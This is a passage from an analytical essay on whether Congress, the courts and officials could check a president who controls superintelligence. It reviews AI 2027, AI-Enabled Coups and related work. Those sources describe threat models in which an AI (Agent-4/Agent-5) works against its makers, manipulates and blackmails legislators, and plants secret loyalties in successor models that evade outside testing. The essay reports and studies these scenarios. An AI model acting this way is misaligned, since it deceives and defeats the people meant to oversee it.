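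Some of their smaller proposals would help outsiders more. Overseers would talk directly to researchers, because Harris and Harris heard repeatedly that AI companies use their policy teams to filter what officials learn. Researchers would have whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems. How much this helps Congress depends on who receives the reports, and security would limit what outsiders can learn. Harris and Harris argue that America would win allies by being as open as possible about its oversight, but also that the information behind major decisions must stay within a very small circle. In the public version of their document, they blacked out part of their description of what the project should build.

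Katzke and Futerman argue that the reason people give for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to. Supporters of a race assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage over every other military. If so, the few people who controlled the system, whether they were a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. A coup would be far more likely to succeed, and liberal democracy would survive only if those people were competent and well-meaning. A race makes this worse because the winner has to work fast and in secret, and so without public input. Winning a race meant to defend democracy might therefore end democracy in the United States.

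Katzke and Futerman give too little support for the step from foreign to domestic power. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but this gave President Truman no new way to make Congress pass his bills. Their argument works only if superintelligence can also do the domestic work for which a president now needs people, such as policing, surveillance and administration. That is plausible, but it is a separate assumption from military superiority abroad.

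They doubt that anything could effectively limit the controllers' power if the controllers refused to obey, and think the best remaining outcome might then be "enlightened despotism". One solution would be a system that puts moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. They prefer an international agreement not to build superintelligence, verified by inspections, so that no president would have the chance to misuse it.

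### A small committee takes over in *AI 2027*

A scenario has to specify details that a policy paper can leave vague. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed scenario, describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, develops superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and Scott Alexander is a blogger. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote two endings and stress that both are forecasts, not recommendations.

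For most of the story, the executive knows far more than the other branches. In early 2027, only a small group at OpenBrain, a few dozen government officials and many Chinese spies know what the company's best model can do. OpenBrain keeps the White House informed because the executive is "basically the only actor that can stop them now". When the Pentagon requires security clearances, some employees who worry about AI safety lose their jobs because their superiors fear they might talk to outsiders.

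In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo in October 2027 containing evidence that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against its makers. The public hears of Agent-4 for the first time, and Congress responds by subpoenaing officials, executives and researchers. *AI 2027* never mentions the subpoenas again, so readers don't learn whether anyone complied, or what Congress did if they didn't.

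The White House responds to the scandal by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. Because the committee is created by contract, Congress has no vote on it. Officials also consider replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone they trust, but drop the idea after employees protest fiercely. The company still needs its staff at that point, and their objections restrain the White House more than the subpoenas do.

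The committee then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. It votes 6 to 4 to slow down in the ending where humanity survives, and 6 to 4 to continue in the ending where humanity goes extinct, a difference of two members' votes.

#### The ending in which people keep control

After the vote to slow down, Congress passes some payments for workers who have lost their jobs, but it makes none of the important decisions about AI. In November 2027 the president uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to shut down the most advanced AI projects of five rival companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

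A seizure on this scale would normally end up in court, as Truman's seizure of the steel mills did. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a note why it doesn't in their scenario. The heads of the five companies agree not to sue and accept token payments for their computers, and in return they and many of their staff join the new project. The scenario leaves out the possibility that shareholders or customers might still try to sue. Even so, this deal is the most useful detail about the courts in any of these documents, because it shows how a president could avoid judicial review without disobeying a ruling, by giving the most likely plaintiffs a share of the power.

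The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. Changes to the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules need the full committee's approval. The committee's orders outrank those of any individual leader. All members can read one another's conversations with the AI, which makes it hard to plot in secret. These rules restrain the president, but they work only among people already inside the project. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention no legislator or judge among the members.

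They also consider how a president might escape these limits. As commander-in-chief, the president could claim the right to command military AI systems. In a footnote, an imagined president reasons that nobody voted for the CEO who controls the AI, so an executive order should "reassert democratic authority", and a longer-term solution can wait. This is close to Aschenbrenner's case for putting an elected government in charge. A president could believe it sincerely or use it as a pretext for taking personal control.

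In the scenario, the 2028 presidential election goes ahead, with the vice-president as the governing party's candidate. By March the AI could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the committee gives both main parties the same access to it. Some members support this on principle. Others fear that a colleague would leak news of unequal access and that Congress, the public and the courts would react badly. In September the opposition candidate argues that Congress should control the AI. The vice-president replies that Congress would be too slow, and most voters seem satisfied. He was far behind in March but now leads by five points, and he wins easily in November.

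Kokotajlo and colleagues call this election "mostly fair", which seems generous. In May the government releases a superhuman AI model to the public with instructions to improve people's feelings about AI. According to a note, the public doesn't know about these instructions. AI is the main issue in the campaign and the administration's greatest weakness, so a secret effort to make voters like the administration's record helps only the vice-president, even if both candidates have the same adviser. Because the vice-president wins, the scenario also never shows whether the committee that controls the AI would hand it to an opponent, which would be the committee's hardest test.

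At the end of the scenario, the committee has the real power but lets democratic politics continue. *AI 2027* treats this as unstable, since sooner or later the committee must either give up its control of the AI or use it to subvert democracy. Congress "couldn't do much if it was opposed by all the AIs" that by then run much of the government, industry and the military. If the committee split, neither side could use the AIs alone, and a member who favoured democracy could appeal to Congress. Congress would then have real influence, but its ability to enforce its decisions would in effect depend on a faction of the committee.

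Some members might be willing to share power, while others might try to keep it out of ambition or fear that a superintelligent investigator would uncover their old crimes. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider both outcomes plausible and think the struggle would probably be over by the end of 2028 without outsiders noticing. A separate summary of this ending, the more hopeful of the two, describes the superintelligence as loyal to senior company and government officials, "giving them power over the fate of humanity".

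#### The ending in which AI takes control

If the committee votes to continue, the executive loses control along with everyone else. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which is secretly loyal to Agent-4. The most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5, and most people with access consult it for hours every day. It gives excellent advice, tilted slightly towards its own ends. It also trades favours among politicians and might occasionally blackmail one who is especially stubborn.

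In this ending, the main text of *AI 2027* shows no court and does not mention the 2028 election. By 2029, most people would not resist even if the AI turned on them, because the political institutions are "too thoroughly captured". Legal forms survive, however, and in early 2030 the AI still seeks permission to build factories on land where people live. It has little trouble getting it.

This ending shows how a check could fail without anyone defying it. Legislators who depend on an adviser that the project supplies may stop wanting to use the powers they still have. The ending is little help in judging whether Congress could restrain a president, because the president is being manipulated too.

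### Later work by the same group

Kokotajlo and several co-authors belong to the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group that has since changed some of the story's assumptions. In its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it. This change brings the story closer to the industry as it looked at the start of 2026. It might also make a quiet takeover harder, because companies close to the lead would have more to lose from a forced merger and a stronger reason to go to court.

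In July 2026 the group published its own plan. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a verified agreement between the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly, whereas *AI 2027* had one secret project. The companies would be open about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders could check their work.

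This would probably help the other branches more than anything in *AI 2027* itself. Outside experts could tell a congressional committee what the systems can do, and companies that stay separate from the government could sue it. But presidents would negotiate the agreement, and the openness Kokotajlo describes applies to companies. A president who left the agreement and started a secret government project would bring back the original problem. Axios lists a gridlocked Congress among the obstacles to the proposal, and Kokotajlo told the site it was worth recommending the right policy even to an audience that probably won't listen.

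### What the documents leave out

The table gives each document's answers to the four questions, apart from the group's 2026 work.

| Document | Who gives the orders? | Congress, courts and voters | Who outside the executive could enforce a decision? | What if the executive refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | A government chain of command | Congress pays and the Senate confirms officials; courts and elections carry on | Perhaps allies; otherwise the usual institutions | No answer beyond their long record |
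| US-China commission | The executive, through contracts | Congress creates and funds the project | Nobody named | No answer |
| Harris and Harris | A new chain of command, perhaps with several approvals | Elected representatives have ultimate authority; courts have no role | Left open | Someone halts the project, but they don't say who |
| Katzke and Futerman | A company, a project leader or security officials | No specific roles | Probably nobody | A coup is far more likely to succeed |
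| *AI 2027*, slowdown | A committee that includes the president | Subpoenas, relief payments and an election | Congress, if the committee splits | Congress can do little if all the AIs oppose it |
| *AI 2027*, race | The committee, then the AI | Legislators rely on the AI; no court or election appears | Nobody after 2027 | The question never comes up |

Only Aschenbrenner argues that the existing checks would hold. Harris and Harris think the country would need new ones, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that any would be enough. The commission gives the checks little attention, as do Kokotajlo and colleagues in most of *AI 2027*, but in its final pages they make Congress's influence depend on a split in the committee. A document that mentions Congress is therefore not necessarily evidence that Congress would matter.

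The writers can reasonably defend leaving out some checks. Nobody can model everything, and *AI 2027* already covers chip smuggling, robot factories and the settlement of space. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their uncertainty grows sharply after 2026, that they explored many other branches of the story, and that they would welcome rival versions. Courts may still be operating in a scenario that doesn't mention them, and a short recommendation to Congress doesn't need to restate the Constitution.

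This excuses the commission and many of the gaps in *AI 2027*, but not all of them. *AI 2027* gives the committee's vote count and the vice-president's lead in the polls, but not what happened to the subpoenas, which matters at least as much because it would show whether Congress could still make the executive answer. Proposals should also meet a stricter standard than forecasts, and anyone who recommends creating a power this large should be able to name who could take it away.

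Aschenbrenner defends his view by arguing that American institutions have outlasted earlier shocks, and the record is impressive. The United States held a presidential election in 1864, during a civil war. That August, Abraham Lincoln expected to lose and wrote a private note committing himself to cooperate with the winner. The country held another wartime election in 1944, and civilians kept control of the armed forces after nuclear weapons were invented. But most written constitutions have lasted for far less time than the US Constitution.

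In all these cases, too, the president depended on many people who could refuse to cooperate. Lincoln could not have fought the war without soldiers and officials who supported his opponent, the former general George McClellan. Presidential power depended on such cooperation even when the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb. In January 1946 thousands of American soldiers demonstrated in Manila because they wanted to go home. The army could not replace them all, and within weeks it changed its plans for bringing them back.

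## What would superintelligence change about the executive's need for other people?

The soldiers who demonstrated in Manila had leverage because the army had nobody to put in their place. Superintelligence might supply the replacements, and the case that it would weaken constitutional checks rests mostly on this possibility. The argument has four premises:

1. An executive needs a great many people to carry out its decisions.
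2. Those people can refuse.
3. AI will be able to do their work.
4. The people who build or command the AI can make it obey one person.

If all four are true, soldiers and officials can no longer check a president by refusing orders. Congress could still legislate and courts could still rule, but a president who ignored them would no longer need the cooperation of people who might side with Congress or the courts.

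Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the fullest version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that is better than the best human experts at everything a coup requires, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They say such AI is far beyond what existed when they wrote in April 2025. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

### What refusal does today

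Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators need soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to produce the wealth it spends. One of their examples of officials refusing an order comes from October 1973, when President Nixon told his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy left too. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order.

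The refusals did not save the prosecutor, but they showed the country on a Saturday night that two senior law officers would rather lose their jobs than obey. Within days, members of the House had introduced resolutions to impeach Nixon. In Weingast's terms, the resignations helped people predict what others would regard as going too far. If software had carried out the order, nobody inside the government would have had to object in public.

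A president wouldn't need to replace everyone with AI to remove most of the risk that someone refuses an order. Suppose an unlawful order has to pass through 20 people, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If AI replaces 18 of them, the chance that the remaining two comply is 81 per cent.

The numbers are invented, and real people watch what others do, so they tend to comply or refuse together. They also comply more often than the argument might suggest. American soldiers moved Japanese Americans into camps in 1942, and few refused. Rulers have long looked for enforcers who will hesitate less. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, mentions the old practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they control, and suggests that autonomous weapons would allow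 the same thing on a larger scale. So AI would weaken a check that was never very reliable, though it might weaken it much further than any earlier method did.

Copies of an AI model are even less independent of one another than soldiers are. Ten thousand copies with the same training and instructions will probably all obey an order or all refuse it. That could protect the constitution if they refuse, but it removes the chance that one of them will refuse an order the rest obey, as a single colonel might.

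### How much work could AI do?

Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a leading AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers, each doing about as much thinking as a person. They got this range by dividing the company's likely computing power by that of a human brain.

For the computing power, they use a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that the largest company will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a powerful AI chip. Each can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they assume that the chips achieve 40 per cent of their top speed:

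100 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10²², or roughly 10²³ operations a second.

Estimates for the brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Dividing 10²³ by these estimates gives between 1 million and 10 billion workers.

Only the speed of the chip is well known. The number of chips is a forecast, and the whole range in the answer comes from uncertainty in the brain estimate. The calculation also assumes AI gets as much useful thought out of each operation as a brain does. If AI needed 100 times as many operations, the range would fall to between 10,000 and 100 million workers. The calculation further assumes that every chip runs these workers, with none left for training new models. Davidson and colleagues think the upper end is more plausible, partly because they expect AI to become more efficient once it helps improve itself.

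Even a million copies, the bottom of their range, would work as many hours as nearly 5 million people, because an AI system can work all 8,760 hours in a year and the average American worker works about 1,800. That is more people than the US government's nearly 3 million civilian employees and its active-duty troops combined.

The executive would still need people or robots for physical work such as making arrests, even if a million copies of an AI could read every file in the Justice Department. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. They concede that robots need a lot of technical progress before they can match people at every task.

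This suggests that lawyers, analysts and administrators would probably be the first to lose the power to refuse, followed by infantry and then the mechanics who repair the drones. The office workers have the least physical power to stop an order, but they are often the first to know about it and the best placed to warn everyone else.

A common objection is that governments adopt technology slowly. Armies test equipment for years, and agencies run some very old software. Davidson and colleagues reply that competition between the United States and China will speed up adoption, and that a coup needs only partial automation. They point out that 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. These cases are poor guides to the United States, because soldiers had seized power in both countries several times before and the rest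 of the army stood aside.

However, AI might make standing aside more common. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson says that the loyalty of 10 per cent of military AI systems could be enough for a plotter if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. If only some systems follow a rule to do nothing when the law is in dispute, the rule helps whoever controls the others, even though it sounds cautious.

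Force also depends on factories, fuel and spare parts, and workers can go on strike until robots can handle all of that. Some weapons will stay hard to reach even with superintelligence. Lawfare, a site on national-security law, notes that nuclear submarines are small objects scattered across a vast ocean, that nobody can hack their weapons directly, and that physics limits how far engine noise carries through seawater. This is a good reason to doubt that a company or a foreign state could disarm the United States with software, but it is less reassuring about a president, who already commands the submarines.

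### Making AI obey one person

Davidson and colleagues say an AI workforce has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one person or a small group. Soldiers and officials have consciences, careers and families, and in the United States they swear to support the Constitution. An AI system's loyalties depend on how its developers train it and what its operators tell it to do.

In one of the report's scenarios, the armed forces buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. Everyone is in a hurry, and the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. In another scenario, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it put presidential directives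 first, with minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, and AI takes over the work of human staff.

A president could do all this openly, which may be the most worrying part. Davidson told AXRP that current law might allow the armed forces to program robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief. He thinks the Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the military, but he isn't confident that its text, which wasn't written with robots in mind, would forbid a personally loyal robot army.

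AI could also refuse illegal orders, perhaps more reliably than people do, if its developers trained it to follow the law. Davidson and colleagues expect strong pressure to train military and government systems this way, but they also expect presidents to resist, especially in an emergency. They note that a president with better AI could use it to search for the legal argument most likely to persuade the military's AI to cooperate. The fourth premise is therefore a claim about what leaders could do, and whether they succeed depends on who writes the AI's instructions.

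The report's other two dangers are secret loyalty and exclusive access. Secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden tendency to serve someone other than the person or institution it appears to serve. The head of an AI project could order loyal AI researchers to build it into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, and eventually to military systems. Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI.

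The fictional story of Project Prometheus combines all three. In 2030 the US government merges advanced AI development into one project under Dr Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears what the Pentagon will do with superintelligence, so he consults an AI adviser that nobody else can use. It proposes making every future system secretly loyal to him. Outside testers don't detect the secret loyalty because the project is so far ahead of everyone else. The armed forces deploy the project's drones, tanks and communications systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

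In this story the president is the victim, so even perfect checks on presidents wouldn't have helped. The plot also depends heavily on there being only one project, because a second one with similar abilities might have found the hidden loyalty or supplied some of the tanks. Davidson told AXRP that real armed forces would probably use hundreds of different AI systems in hundreds of kinds of equipment, and that secretly controlling them all might be too hard. He raised this as an obstacle to a company, but a president who openly made loyalty a condition of every purchase would avoid much of it.

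An executive with exclusive access to the best hacking tools could overcome even well-designed military AI. In another scenario, a president restricts these tools to a small group. When the legislature resists him, he hacks the army's robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law.

When asked, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent and called the number "very made up". He explained it as roughly two uncertain steps at 40 per cent each, which would give 16 per cent, and then wondered whether it should be higher because both companies and presidents might try. The figure shows that he takes the risk seriously, but it isn't much use as a forecast.

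### One person and millions of decisions

A president could gain a great deal of control without replacing anyone. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, describes five ways AI could concentrate power in the White House. He argues that practical limits have restrained presidents at least as much as legal limits have, and that AI removes the practical ones.

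| Mechanism | What has limited presidents | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | Emergencies were rare and came to an end | Constant AI-assisted attacks could justify permanent emergency powers |
| Perfect enforcement | The government could pursue only some violations | It could detect every visa overstay or tax error |
| Information dominance | Messages cost time, money and staff | It could send each citizen tailored messages for almost nothing |
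| National-security secrecy | Other branches had some time to learn of an operation and respond | Operations could finish in minutes, for reasons nobody can explain |
| Control of the executive branch | One person can't supervise millions of officials | A model of the president's views could check every decision |

Four of these widen what a president can do. Control of the executive branch is different because it lets one person direct how officials use all the other powers. It would put into practice the unitary executive theory, which holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president personally. Presidents have never had that much control. When Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, won the 1952 election, President Truman predicted that "nothing will happen" when Eisenhower gave orders from the Oval Office.

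Rozenshtein thinks a president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues and leaves the rest to officials. An AI model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts could produce a presidential opinion on everything else, down to the labelling of organic food. Agencies could send every memo through it. The president would periodically review a sample of its decisions to keep it accurate. Rozenshtein points to an early step in 2025, when the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email offering deferred resignation.

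He says all of this could be done without superintelligence, using tools available in October 2025 or within a few years. That seems right for some of the list. According to him, 20 people using the Pentagon's AI system Maven can do work that once took 2,000. But sorting emails is much easier than judging whether a wetlands rule fits a president's policies, and a model might get the president's views wrong thousands of times before anyone noticed. Automation could also reduce a president's control, as in his example of a military AI that disables a foreign power's air defences before dawn, when the president doesn't learn of it until breakfast.

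Rozenshtein and Davidson both expect AI to weaken officials' refusal as a check on the president, Davidson because the president could replace them and Rozenshtein because the president could keep them and watch them more closely. Watched officials could still resign, as Richardson did. But they could no longer resist quietly, for example by misreading an instruction or leaving it at the bottom of a pile, because a system that reads every message would detect it. Rozenshtein suggests that this friction, which presidents regard as a fault, may help protect the country from tyranny.

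### A state that can do without its citizens

Governments also need people they never give orders to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and soldiers. Governments paid for schools when they needed educated workers, and had a reason to extend political rights when they needed willing soldiers. This dependence may give citizens more influence over the state than elections do, though elections are more visible.

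AI could reduce the executive's need for other people. If machines produced most of a country's wealth, the government could live off taxes on AI profits. If machines also protected the government, it would have less to fear from protests or from police officers who sympathised with the protesters. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Davidson and colleagues make the same comparison.

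This would be a big change for the United States, because taxes on individuals' incomes and payrolls supply roughly four fifths of federal revenue. The oil comparison isn't decisive, though. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so oil money may do more to keep autocrats in power than to bring down an established democracy. A government that taxed a few AI companies would also depend on those companies, and they could use that dependence to bargain with it. A government-run project would remove that dependence too, because the executive would control the machines that produced the income.

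This argument requires only that many people make sensible decisions to use cheaper labour, not that anyone plots a coup. It also depends on AI improving and spreading for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they tend to assume uninterrupted technological progress. Kulveit and colleagues worry mostly that people in general, including presidents, will lose power. Their argument bears on constitutional checks because a president who gains little from citizens' cooperation loses little when they withdraw it in protest.

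### Would the other side have AI too?

We have assumed so far that only the executive has AI. Congress, courts, companies and newspapers could use it too, and if they did, they might keep up with the executive.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines what happens to checks when overseers can't follow what they are overseeing, and uses central banks as a contrast. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still question its governor, and the government can eventually appoint someone else, so a strong check can make up for a weak one. But these checks all work only because outsiders can judge for themselves whether the bank is doing its job. If an institution is far more capable than its overseers, they lose that ability and the checks fail together.

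Rost is writing about an AI system that itself holds a limited role in government, so his conclusion doesn't transfer directly to a human president who uses AI. People can see without special expertise that a president has cancelled an election, but it is much harder to tell whether a surveillance system singles out the president's opponents. Legislators, judges and voters would all need help from someone who understood the system and didn't work for the president. Without such a person, three checks would protect the country little better than one. One objection to Rost's argument is that he rigged the test by judging a superhuman system by democratic standards. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards. He also accepts that several AI systems checking one another might change the result.

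Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Davidson why other people wouldn't use their own AI to stop a coup. Davidson answered that nobody else can load software onto the army's robots. An opponent's AI can analyse and advise, but it has no legal authority to act. A Congress with capable AI might therefore understand exactly what the president was doing and still be unable to prevent it.

Rivals' AI might also be out of date. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate of a 40 per cent chance that better software alone brings three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates its own research. A few months' lead would then be enormous. If progress is slower, several competing companies could keep one another in check, and Davidson thinks two would provide much of the benefit, since each could inspect the other's systems for hidden loyalties. A government-run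 project that absorbed its rivals would remove this protection.

### The nuclear comparison

For about eighty years, presidents have controlled weapons that could destroy the country, and none has ended elections. This is probably the best historical reason to doubt that superintelligence would be different.

The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the written rule to 1948, when the National Security Council agreed that the decision to use atomic weapons belonged to the president. Even military leaders cannot overrule the president's order to use them, according to the Congressional Research Service. The country has held 20 presidential elections since then, including the one in 1948. Sitting presidents lost four of them, and all four left office.

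Two features of nuclear command would probably carry over to superintelligence. The first is that a safety measure can become a permanent concentration of power. *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* explains that Truman kept the decision to use nuclear weapons for himself to limit what his generals could do. The arrangement still rests largely on policy and tradition, and it has been hard to change. Dumbacher cites a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with it, but few members of Congress have signed on to bills that would limit it. The second feature is the need for speed. A president may have less than ten minutes to respond to incoming missiles, which leaves no time to consult Congress. Supporters of a superintelligence project could make the same case for letting one person decide.

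Less reassuringly, elections can evidently continue for decades after one check on the executive has stopped working. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* that nuclear weapons are incompatible with the US Constitution. In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), she says that they leave the population with no say over whether the country goes to war. Kirkus Reviews objects that she never explains how Congress's authorisations of force since 1941 differ much from formal declarations of war, and that she doesn't separate the effects of nuclear weapons from those of other causes. The second criticism is fair, since a large standing army would have strengthened presidents anyway. Even so, Congress has no part in deciding on a nuclear launch, which could be the largest act of war in history.

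The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that nuclear weapons are nearly useless for governing, as Truman's dealings with Congress after 1945 showed. An executive can't use them to audit a journalist, read an official's email or clear a square without destroying the city around it. Everyone would also know at once if one were used, and its use would break what Dumbacher calls a taboo. An executive can use AI every day for small, deniable acts, many of them legal, and this kind of gradual overreach rarely provokes united resistance.

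Nuclear weapons also did little to reduce the president's need for other people. Officers confirm a launch order and crews carry it out. They are not a strong check, since the Congressional Research Service reports that doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a revised order than to a refusal. But a president has to take those consultations into account, and Dumbacher notes that US policy requires a human to make the decision itself. Armed forces made up of AI systems could carry out orders without any such consultation.

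The end of Donald Trump's first term shows how little nuclear weapons help a president who wants to stay in power. Trump had sole authority to launch them until noon on 20 January 2021, but he needed other people to help him overturn his election defeat. In the weeks before he left office, he pressed Georgia's secretary of state to find more votes, the Justice Department to cast doubt on the results, and his vice-president to reject electoral votes, and they refused. A president with loyal AI could have replaced the Justice Department's lawyers, but not the vice-president or Georgia's secretary of state, because they held elected offices of their own.

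## Can a legislature constrain the project?

Members of Congress hold elected office, so a president can't replace them with AI. But Congress commands no agencies. It depends on people in the executive to act on its votes by stopping payments, handing over documents or leaving their posts.

### Vetoes and removal

Congress can write the law that founds the project and sets what it may build, who may use the result and what it must report. If the president vetoes a later change and every member votes, Congress needs 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators to override the veto. A president can therefore keep a power with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators.

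This makes a power much easier to grant than to take back. In 2019 Congress approved $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, far less than President Trump wanted, and he declared a national emergency so he could take billions more from military accounts. Both chambers voted to end the emergency. Trump vetoed their resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short of the required two-thirds.

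The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end a national emergency by a vote of both chambers that the president could not veto. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court ruled that such votes were unconstitutional. Congress now needs two thirds of each chamber to override a veto and end an emergency that the president declared alone.

A president could start a superintelligence project in much the same way, under laws that already exist, and then veto any bill to restrict it. Trump described the general strategy shortly before the midterm elections of November 2026. If Republicans lost Congress, he said, "I guess I'll become Mr. Veto", and he expected Democrats to make a deal after a month or two, according to Bickerton (2026), in *Could Trump be impeached if Democrats win midterms?*

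The president cannot veto an impeachment, but conviction takes 67 senators, the same number needed to override a veto. *Trump Just Lost His Impeachment Shield* (Crawford, 2026) counts up to 56 Democrats in the new Senate, so a conviction would need at least 11 Republicans. Seven voted to convict Trump in 2021.

| What Congress wants to do | House votes | Senate votes |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse new money | 218 is enough | 51 is enough |
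| Pass a law the president accepts | 218 | 51 |
| Pass a law over a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Impeach and remove a president | 218 | 67 |

Impeachment depends less on the executive's cooperation than most of Congress's tools do, because the House and Senate run the whole process themselves. But they still need evidence, and most of it would be in the project's own files. Thirty-four senators can also keep a president in office by voting to acquit, and a president could focus a system that was very good at persuasion, or at finding out what people want to hide, on winning those votes.

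### If the project earns its own money

The need for appropriations gives Congress an unusual advantage, because the money stops if Congress does nothing, and a president can't veto inaction. Congress used this advantage in 1973 to end the American bombing of Cambodia. Nixon vetoed an immediate ban on paying for the bombing, but he needed new money for the rest of the government by the end of June, so he accepted a ban that took effect on 15 August, the day the bombing stopped.

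A superintelligence project might need less funding from the legislature than a war does, because private investors have already paid for most of the data centres. If a president seized them and the owners won compensation in court, the Treasury could pay from a standing fund for judgments against the government, without a new vote.

Congress also gives up some of its annual control voluntarily. In July 2025 it gave the Pentagon about $150 billion on top of its regular budget, most of it to spend over four years. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that fiscal 2025 was the first full year the armed forces spent under a continuing resolution. A continuing resolution is a stopgap law that mostly repeats the previous year's amounts, so it gives Congress little chance to attach new conditions. The committee's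 draft would provide about $1.07 trillion for fiscal 2027. A modest secret project could be hidden in one per cent of that, nearly $11 billion, but not a full one, which Aschenbrenner expects to cost trillions of dollars.

The executive sometimes moves money without permission. When Congress failed to pass a budget in October 2025, the administration paid soldiers with about $8 billion meant for research. Several budget lawyers thought this was illegal, but few members of Congress wanted to be the ones who stopped soldiers' pay.

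Superintelligence could also let the project pay for itself. Suppose its AI designs medicines or trades shares and makes $50 billion a year. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act, which dates from 1849, requires officials who receive money for the government to pay it into the Treasury without deducting anything. The project would then need an appropriation to spend its profits, just as it would to spend tax revenue.

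Congress can make exceptions, and has done so for the Postal Service and the Federal Reserve, among others. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld, by 7 votes to 2, the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws money from the Federal Reserve each year without a new vote in Congress. The majority held that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and authorise spending for stated purposes. A clause that let the project keep its earnings would therefore probably be constitutional. If Congress did nothing, the money would then continue instead of running out, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to stop it over a president's veto.

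Without such a clause, spending the earnings would be illegal, and an official who did so knowingly would be committing a crime under the Antideficiency Act. But the Justice Department decides whether to bring charges, and it appears never to have prosecuted anyone under that act.

Iran-Contra is the closest precedent for a government operation that earned its own money. In 1984 Congress cut off military aid to the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Members of President Reagan's National Security Council staff secretly sold missiles to Iran and passed some of the profit, about $3.8 million, to the rebels. Oliver North, one of the staff members, testified that the director of the CIA had wanted a permanent organisation that could pay for its own covert operations.

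The scheme depended on arms dealers, pilots and middlemen, and it collapsed in late 1986 after Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and a Lebanese magazine reported the missile sales. An AI that made money by trading or writing software would need far fewer accomplices. It would still need electricity and chips, and suppliers might refuse payments they thought were unlawful, so the legislature's control of the budget would probably still constrain the project somewhat. But that control is much more effective at preventing a project than at stopping one that has become profitable.

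### Subpoenas and confirmations

A congressional committee can summon the project's managers and demand its records. If they refuse, the House can hold them in contempt and ask federal prosecutors to charge them, but those prosecutors work for the attorney general, whom the president appoints and can dismiss. For decades, the Justice Department has declined to prosecute officials who withheld information on the president's instructions.

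The House can also sue, but lawsuits are slow. Its Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019. He testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office. If Davidson is right that AI could make three years' worth of progress in four months, a committee that waited two years for a witness would be asking about a system the project had already replaced. In principle, the House could send its own officers to arrest someone, as Congress last did in the 1930s, but they are unlikely to get past the guards at a secret military site.

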